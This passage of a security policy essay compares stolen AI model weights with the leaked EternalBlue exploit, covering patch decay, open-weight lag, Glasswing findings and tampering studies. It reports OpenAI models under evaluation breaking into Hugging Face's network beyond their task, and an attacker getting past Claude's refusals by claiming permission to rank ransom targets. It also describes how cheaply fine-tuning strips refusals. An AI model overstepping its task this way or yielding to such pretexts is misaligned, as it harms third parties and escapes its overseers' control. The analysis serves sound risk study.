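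These firms count only flaws that somebody attacked, a small minority of all published flaws. For a leaked exploit, that is the right group to look at, because the flaw is known to be usable and the exploit is already written. Defenders had unusually good odds against EternalBlue by this standard, because the patch came out 31 days before the leak. WannaCry still infected machines in 150 countries.

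### What is left after 28 days, one year and five years

A simple formula shows how the speed of patching and the share of machines that never get a patch work together. Suppose a fraction f of machines will stay vulnerable for good, and that the rest of the vulnerable machines halve in number every h days. After t days, the share still vulnerable is

f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

The formula fits Verizon's 2024 figures reasonably well with f at 8% and h at 49 days, so half of all machines are safe by day 55. Of a million vulnerable machines, about 700,000 are still vulnerable after 28 days, 85,000 after a year and 80,000 after five years. On day 59, when WannaCry struck, 48% would still be vulnerable under the formula.

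The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of equipment. For edge devices, it uses Verizon's 2025 figures. The rows for mobile phones and industrial control systems, which run machinery in factories and power plants, are illustrations rather than measurements. RAND's cost study found that minor software updates came out every 20 days on average for phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. The table uses those intervals as h, which assumes that half the remaining owners install each update, and keeps the 8% floor.

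| Equipment | h (days) | f | After 28 days | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations' systems | 49 | 8% | 70% | 9% | 8% |
| Edge devices | 32 | 46% | 75% | 46% | 46% |
| Mobile phones | 20 | 8% | 43% | 8% | 8% |
| Industrial control systems | 178 | 8% | 90% | 30% | 8% |

The first-month figures are probably too optimistic for large organisations, because Verizon found that patching hardly picked up until after day 30. The edge device row is too pessimistic. An organisation that had fixed nine of its ten firewalls hadn't fully fixed the flaw, so the share of vulnerable devices was probably lower than 46%. The last column is also too pessimistic, because the floor is permanent there, while people do throw old machines away.

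The number of vulnerable machines matters most to someone attacking the internet at random, but an intruder targeting one company may need only a single unpatched computer. If each computer had an independent 8% chance of lacking the patch, a network of 20 would contain at least one vulnerable machine 81% of the time, and a network of 100 almost always. Companies tend to patch most of their computers together, so this calculation overstates the risk for a well-run firm. But it helps explain how NotPetya did so much damage more than three months after the patch, especially since the malware could use stolen passwords to spread from one unpatched machine to others.

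### EternalBlue in the years after the patch

EternalBlue is the obvious case to check against the formula, although each count of vulnerable machines covers something slightly different. Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* found at least 91,081 internet-facing devices still vulnerable after WannaCry. Shodan is a search engine for connected devices, so its count misses machines behind a company's firewall. After WannaCry, Elad Erez of the security firm Imperva released a free scanner for finding vulnerable machines. It identified 60,000 out of about 537,000, or 11%, according to Linux Today's *EternalBlue Vulnerability Scanner Statistics Reveal Exposed Hosts Worldwide*. The people who ran it had chosen to check, so they may have been more careful or more worried than average.

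Five years after the patch, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, could still find thousands of exposed systems, even after discounting half its detections. The formula predicts that the number of exposed systems would fall to about a sixth between WannaCry and the five-year mark, from Shodan's count of 91,081 to roughly 15,000. "Thousands" is consistent with that prediction, but also with many other values for the floor.

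Attackers kept using the exploit long after WannaCry had faded, and Verdict reported that use of the exploit reached a peak afterwards. Verdict also cited almost a million machines still running the first version of SMB, but a machine can run that version and still be patched. In Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem*, a security specialist said the exploit no longer worked well against servers facing the internet, but worked "way too well" once an attacker was inside a network. He estimated that fewer than a million systems were vulnerable, but that this was enough for criminals' purposes. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, said that attempts to exploit the flaw remotely were still the top network threat his company detected.

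Detections measure how often people attempt an attack, and automated attempts take almost no effort. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reported about 1.5 million EternalBlue connections to the company's honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, from machines hosted by the cloud company Digital Ocean. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, sent about 8 million connections of other kinds. Rapid7 suspected that Microsoft made sure its customers' machines came with the patch, while Digital Ocean left routine maintenance to its customers.

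Many of the remaining machines seem to have had nobody looking after them. Rapid7 found that most of the Windows computers it could see sharing files over the internet still had the default settings of an automatic installation, and concluded that their owners had almost certainly exposed them by accident. Other owners know about the problem but can't easily fix it. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* lists health-care machinery, office printers and storage devices among the affected equipment. Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* says the danger today is mainly to organisations that rely on such old systems, which are expensive to replace or upgrade. Both companies sell security products, but their account fits the Dark Reading interview and the SANS count.

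A writer in War on the Rocks, who had studied the risks with computer scientist Tyler Moore, suggested that people may exaggerate the harm from state hacking operations that go wrong, and that the effects may be temporary. The worst of the damage from EternalBlue was over within a few months, but attackers could still use the exploit to move easily through badly maintained networks for years.

### Which targets outlast the patch

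How quickly a leaked exploit loses its value depends mostly on who maintains the target. Against a phone or cloud server that updates itself, it may lose most of its value within weeks of the patch. Large organisations take a couple of months to patch half of their vulnerable systems, which leaves plenty of time for an attacker who already has working code. Against a spy agency's best-defended targets, the exploit probably stops working as soon as the patch arrives, so the state that built it loses more from a leak than the criminals who obtain it.

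Some machines never get a patch. Ablon and Bogart found 13 exploits in their collection for products whose vendors had stopped maintaining them, and called the flaws "immortal". Another 21 relied on flaws that vendors had unknowingly removed from newer versions but that remained usable against older ones. Microsoft had also stopped maintaining Windows XP, but it made an exception and released a patch after WannaCry had started to spread.

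Nobody can patch stolen weights. Patching ordinary software still helps against a thief who uses the model for hacking, since it closes the flaws the model finds, one at a time. But while patching a machine made EternalBlue useless against it, a thief with a capable model can ask the model to look for another flaw.

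## Do stolen weights lose their value with time?

Nevo and Ord seem to disagree about how long stolen weights stay valuable because they are talking about different kinds of value. Nevo is talking about what the model can do, and thinks that a model able to help with something terrible keeps that ability after its developer has built a better one. Ord's original figures are for the training cost a thief saves, which falls to a sixteenth of its initial level after two years.

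A stolen model keeps its capabilities, and they improve if the holder trains it further. Its lead over the models anyone can download shrinks as better free models appear. The number of targets open to it also shrinks, but only if defenders fix the flaws that a model like it can find.

EternalBlue's value depended almost entirely on the number of unpatched machines. The exploit always did the same thing, and its holders lost their advantage over everyone else on the day the Shadow Brokers published it. A model stolen in secret could fall behind newer models within a year while many targets were still vulnerable to it.

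### What the model can do

The man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies used models that were already aging. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the original report on the case, he had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the firm and was attacking other companies from it. The friend copied the hacker's working directory before cleaning the server. This gave OALABS complete logs of his sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents (programs that let a model write files and run commands on a computer), which he had been running there.

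The attacker's copy of Claude was also stolen. A software developer had been using it for website design until somebody broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, the whole server was on a host the attacker controlled. The logs show that he used Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring. He called this security research, and Claude ranked the companies by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine".

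OALABS notes that the models were at least a generation behind the best available when it published its findings in June. Their age had not made them any worse at this kind of work. The case doesn't show how often the method fails, because nobody has published how many companies he tried and failed to enter.

OALABS also thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably have done the same but, like Uren with Qwen 3.6, didn't test this. If they are right, the man would have gained nothing by stealing weights, since he could have downloaded a suitable model for free.

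Hackers don't seem to have switched away from closed models in large numbers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat research group, of AI chat histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels were still using mostly closed models in August. But the study may undercount models that hackers run at home, because its material included prompt histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and home use may leave fewer traces for Talos to find. Closed models may also remain popular because they work well and hackers can get around the refusals.

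Someone who holds weights can also improve them. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3, about two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the long first stage. By October GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on one measure of hacking ability. Z.ai had built the base model itself and had the staff and data to keep training it. A thief who took only the weights would lack that staff and data, though a state with its own AI laboratories might have them.

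A stolen model's abilities don't decay, and a skilled holder could increase them with further training. Exploits can't be improved this way, so nobody can train EternalBlue to break into a patched machine.

### The lead over free models

Banerjee argued that stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Two groups have measured this lag, and both found it longer.

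*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight model lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the best model in the world was last not clearly better than it.

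The estimated lag depends a lot on what counts as "clearly better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 in Epoch's data, above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released five months before Kimi.

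The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, which is another reason to think four months is a low estimate. Epoch gives two more reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. Companies also hold back some of their best closed models, which don't appear in the index. Banerjee thinks these unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing.

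An average over many skills may be a poor guide to hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

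The seven-month figure comes from a longer exercise called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. This is the closest thing to a test of OALABS's claim, because Opus 4.5 did most of the work in the Addis Ababa case. The result supports the claim for GLM-5.2, but not for the smaller models that people run at home. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another leading open-weight model, did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't the best model even then.

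AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the long exercise as weaker evidence. A model's progress through a network also doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. In tests during 2025 it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed since then.

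AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later results suggest this will take longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest stages of building an exploit. The summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3's lag on hacking. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so we can't tell from their two figures whether the gap has widened since July.

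The lag also differs between the stages of a hack. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the security firm AISLE gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos's main discoveries. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One small open model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, while another labeled the code secure.

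AISLE had given the models the right function, which Mythos had to find for itself, and had told them where the function's input came from. Fort says the experiment doesn't show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw on their own. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the flaw in the fixed code, AISLE gave six of the models both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the unfixed code, but correctly cleared the fixed code in only 6 of 18. A thief could tolerate many false alarms, since he needs only one real flaw, but he would have to test them all.

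The small models did worse at turning the flaw into an attack. Mythos's attack code was more than three times too long for the space the flaw provided, so Mythos split it over 15 separate requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several proposed other workarounds, which AISLE did not test. AISLE sells a system that finds flaws with a mixture of models, so it benefits if people believe the system around a model matters more than the model. Its results still fit the government tests, which also found open models furthest behind at building exploits. A thief with Mythos would probably have had only a small lead in recognising a flaw in a given piece of code, and a larger one in searching whole programs and writing the attack.

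### How long the lead lasts

Suppose someone steals a model m months before its developer releases it, and free models match it L months after the release. The thief then has something that nobody can download for about

m + L months

This follows from Banerjee's points about unreleased models and the open-weight lag, though he doesn't write it as a sum. If the weights are stolen after release, m is negative, and the advantage is gone once the model has been on sale for L months. For L, the table uses Epoch's four months, the upper end of AISI's 2026 estimate for hacking, and the upper end of its 2025 estimate.

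| Time of theft | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after release | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Three months before release | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Six months before release | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |

The thief also has to spend some of this time getting the model to run. After the release, paying customers can use the same model through the developer, and the thief's remaining advantage over them is that he can do things the developer would refuse or notice.

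This calculation would no longer hold if companies stopped publishing weights. L would then have no upper limit, and a stolen model would keep its lead until somebody leaked another one. Some companies have already become more selective. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch lists its large Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's own service. L would also grow if American companies stopped others from training on their models' answers, assuming the House committee is right that Chinese developers depend on this.

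If the thief, or someone who steals from him, publishes the weights, he loses his lead at once because everyone has the model. The EternalBlue exploit was published after it was stolen, and the damage followed its publication. So the end of a thief's lead may harm everyone else more than it harms him.

If the developer never releases the model, m has no end date. Anthropic said in May that it had not yet released models of Mythos's class to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Withholding a model reduces ordinary misuse, but it also makes the stolen weights more valuable, because the thief has no legitimate customers to compete with.

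The lead also matters to the people defending computers. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar models become available without safeguards. A thief who takes the model before its release gets it m months before those defenders do. By giving selected companies early access to Mythos, Anthropic in effect let defenders start preparing sooner.

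### The targets that remain open

The results of Project Glasswing, the early access program, show how quickly defenders can remove the targets a thief with the same model would look for.

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

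Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. If the same share holds for the rest, Mythos found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

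By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to project maintainers, who had patched 75. It explained that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers were overloaded, partly by poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

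The later numbers are harder to interpret. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. In September the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and hadn't checked it properly. He also found that, among the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In 18 cases somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

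Two months later the total had reached 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger listed 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) links the delay to a shortage of people to check the findings. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of his 45 reports, decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity.

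On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher count from Anthropic, with 629 patches confirmed among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. That is 12%, close to the 14% of serious flaws that maintainers had patched by May. The 629 patches amount to less than 2% of all 37,966 findings, or still only about 3% if half the findings were worthless.

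A thief with the same model could probably find many of the remaining flaws again, and he could skip most of the work that slows the defenders down, such as writing careful reports, waiting for a volunteer to reply and making sure that a fix breaks nothing else. But he would still have to turn the flaws into attacks. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using only two of them. The flaws may be hard to use, or hackers without a model like Mythos may not have found them before the patches came out.

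Companies that fix their own code do much better than volunteers. Anthropic says users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, using a weaker model than Mythos, and the 18,000 issues in the EconoTimes headline were in Anthropic's own systems. A stolen model would therefore lose some targets sooner than others. Within months, large software companies might fix most of the flaws it could find, while flaws in thinly staffed open-source projects, and in the many products that include their code, would stay open much longer.

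Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. In open-source software, the repaired code is often public before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would only have to click once. GLM-5.3 is free to download, so an attacker wouldn't need stolen weights for this, but would have to act before users received the update.

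Anthropic expects the balance to shift towards defenders eventually, once developers use such models to catch bugs before they ship software. A stolen model would then be less useful for hacking, even though its abilities hadn't changed, because defenders will have newer models than the thief. There is much less reason to hope for this with the biological attacks that worry Nevo and Amodei, where a defense may take years to reach people. If a stolen model could help someone create a new virus, almost everybody might still be unprotected long after free models had caught up with it.

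## How much wider the uses of weights are, and how far weights can be changed

One model can help with many kinds of harm, while EternalBlue only opened unpatched Windows machines. This is a large part of the case for treating a theft of weights as worse than the 2017 leak. But the comparison overstates the difference, because attackers combine exploits with other tools, and because models are much better at some tasks than at others.

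### How narrow a leaked exploit is in practice

Attackers used EternalBlue for different purposes. One group mined cryptocurrency, WannaCry's makers demanded ransoms, and NotPetya's makers destroyed data. They all broke in the same way and changed only the software they ran afterward.

Attack frameworks make such changes routine. Metasploit, a free toolkit popular with security testers and criminals, keeps exploits separate from payloads, so a user can choose one of each. Its contributors added a version of EternalBlue about a month after the leak. Other programmers adapted the exploit to versions of Windows that the leaked tool couldn't attack, but their adaptations still needed the same flaw.

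It is therefore fairer to compare a stolen model with a whole toolbox of exploits and payloads than with EternalBlue alone. A toolbox covers many flaws in many products, but only those that somebody has already found. It also needs an operator who can work out what the target is running, choose a suitable tool, and think of something else when it fails. A capable model can look for new flaws and do some of the operator's work.

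### How much of an attack a model can carry out

AISI measured this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The tests began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

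Such tasks test one skill at a time, but The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, runs from scouting the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An exploit like EternalBlue might have helped with a step or two, and a person would have had to plan and carry out the rest.

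A month later AISI had tested a newer snapshot of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer snapshot also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier snapshot had got stuck in that simulation's ordinary office systems.

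Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The newer snapshot's true improvement on The Last Ones may therefore be smaller than the measured one. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence of progress.

An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if he has many targets. If a model has a 30% chance of taking over each of ten networks as weak as AISI's, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of taking over at least one.

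Real networks may be harder to attack than AISI's simulated ones, which had no active defenders and where a model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also gave the models a foothold inside the network at the start, which is what EternalBlue gave its users. The simulations show that a model can do much of an attacker's work after a break-in at a small, badly defended company. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one.

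The same tests also show how uneven models are. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this performance "jagged". One weakness it lists is trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work, which matters a good deal in a 32-step attack. The report was published in February, before Mythos Preview, so that weakness may have shrunk.

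An uneven model is less useful to a thief who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Nolan that smaller models might match Mythos's results, but only with more technical skill, careful instructions and better tools. He thought models like Mythos would make sophisticated attacks much easier for people without that skill.

### What further training can change

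Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights using a fairly small set of new examples, so the model keeps most of what it has already learned. It can change what the model agrees to do, the views it expresses, and how well it does a particular kind of work. The first two have proved much easier to change than the third.

The Texas laboratory Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to stop it repeating the Chinese government's positions. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, and that the model kept its other abilities. The retraining took about 52.8 million tokens, which Nous called insignificant compared with the cost of the original training. Nous made these measurements itself, and others might define propaganda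 differently.

Nous concluded that the bias was shallow, because Alibaba had added it late in training and only lightly. Developers also add safety training late, after the model has learned most of what it knows, which may be one reason it is easy to undo.

### Taking out the refusals

Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that it had recently become much easier. The maker of one free tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). He has an incentive to report large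 numbers, and downloads don't show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, found a growing number of models that people had modified to get around their safeguards. Michigan Public counted over 6,000 models on the site that had been altered in one common way, up from about 600 in 2024. A CBS News search for models altered in the same way returned more than 8,000 results.

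These figures don't form a trend, because a search by name, a count of models and a count of repositories measure different things. The site also often lists several versions of one model, so it has fewer distinct models than listings. But anyone who wants a model that rarely refuses can find one without having to alter one themselves.

The Irish Times notes that people can't easily do this to Claude or ChatGPT, because outsiders have no access to the models' inner workings. Stolen weights would give the thief that access.

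The best evidence on how much ability survives tampering comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They excluded alterations that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth.

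At least one kind of tampering worked on every model. Each model's worst score was above 0.74, and for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights it was between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Even training on harmless material weakened some refusals.

The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without it, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much may comply with every request but retain little knowledge. A convincing answer can also be wrong, and the harmfulness score doesn't measure whether someone could carry out the instructions.

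### Raising a model's abilities

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how far a determined attacker could go beyond removing refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. A state with a modest AI programme or a very well-funded criminal group might fit that description.

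Training the model to stop refusing cut its refusals of unsafe requests to almost 0%, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same.

Further training then raised the model's scores on many of the biology tests. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat human experts' score of about 20%. Part of the gain across the biology tests came from no longer refusing and part from greater ability, including better use of a web browser. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

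The altered model was hardly better at hacking. It did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, by a margin that could be chance. In simulated networks it never succeeded without hints, and neither did OpenAI's stronger closed model, o3. Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of improving the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed after so many failures.

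Removing refusals couldn't help with these hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those general skills, and a little more training on security puzzles didn't fix these problems.

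Overall, the altered model scored below o3, although it did about as well in external biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged even this version to be below the "High" level in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI then released the weights.

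OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had a reason to welcome this result. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were small and contained no real zero-days, and their tools were simple. They also didn't alter the rival open-weight models, which therefore looked weaker in the comparison than they would be in an attacker's hands.

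GLM-5.3 points the other way on hacking, since it improved through further training alone, but few thieves would have Z.ai's staff and data.

The general skills that gpt-oss lacked matter most to someone holding stolen weights. AISI's results suggest that the best closed models had many of them by the spring of 2026. A thief would get those skills with the file and would only have to remove the refusals, which costs little. So the gpt-oss study is reassuring about what an attacker can add to a weak model, but much less so about the theft of a strong one.

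The two fields also differ in how much refusals matter. Refusals kept gpt-oss from answering questions about biological threats but had no effect on the hacking tests. But those tests were competition puzzles, and a model may well refuse a request to attack a named company. Even so, the man in Addis Ababa got past the refusals by claiming to have permission.

### Weights that resist tampering

A stolen model would be less useful to a thief if its refusals could survive further training. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to achieve this. Hossain and colleagues tested five models that other researchers had published with such defenses built in. They also added seven defenses to each of three ordinary models. None of the defenses withstood the full range of tampering while leaving the model's abilities intact.

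Among the published models, the one defended with TAR came closest. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anybody had tampered with it. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A company that sells access to its model would be unlikely to accept such a loss to protect against theft.

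Defenses did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short training run with only 2% harmful examples, and tuned the defense in advance, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong version of the same attack, every score was at least 0.82. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers found that the best resist several hundred.

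All of these defenses try to make a model keep refusing. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for an attacker to unlock. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues argued for this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and reported that their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on biological text. The models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues tested only defenses based on refusal, so their results don't show how well filtering works.

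OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several collections of biology texts, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving. Removing much more might have a larger effect, but the model could also lose abilities that medical researchers want.

A developer has to build in any such protection before the theft, since it can't patch a copy that somebody else already has.

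### When the tool does more than its user asked

Unlike an exploit, which does nothing until somebody uses it, an AI agent can take steps nobody asked for. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that an attacker who deploys such an agent is "initiating a process whose specific trajectory they cannot fully predict".

Three months later, on 16 July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system had broken into part of its internal network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, and from there collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible.

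Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable". On 29 July OpenAI added that it was working with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

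These models attacked another company even though OpenAI was running them with its own staff and monitoring. A thief running similar weights would probably have fewer safeguards against such attacks and less experience with the model. The risk matters most to a state that wants to keep its theft secret, because an agent that attacks the wrong target or sets off an alarm could reveal the theft. AISI's simulations don't show how discreet an agent can be, because they don't penalize agents for getting caught.

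Older malware could also escape its makers' control. WannaCry and NotPetya spread between machines by themselves and reached victims their makers had probably never heard of. But each copy followed fixed instructions, so defenders who understood one copy understood the rest, and Marcus Hutchins could halt new copies of WannaCry by registering one web address. An AI agent can try something else when its first approach fails, so it is harder to stop, and harder for the person who started it to predict.

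A thief who wants to cause as much damage as possible might not care if the agent goes further than instructed, because the thief loses little and everybody else suffers from the loss of control.

### What defenders can do with weights

When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it first tried leading closed models, which CBS News says included Claude Opus and Fable. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell someone responding to an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

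Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own equipment before an incident. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on closed models, and that it has told the providers about the problem.

The companies that signed July's letter in support of open weights similarly argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also thought that open models make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei disputed the related claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

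Defenders have also gained from models whose weights stay private, as Project Glasswing showed, and from models built for defense. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They warn that the same tools can help attackers find flaws, and cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

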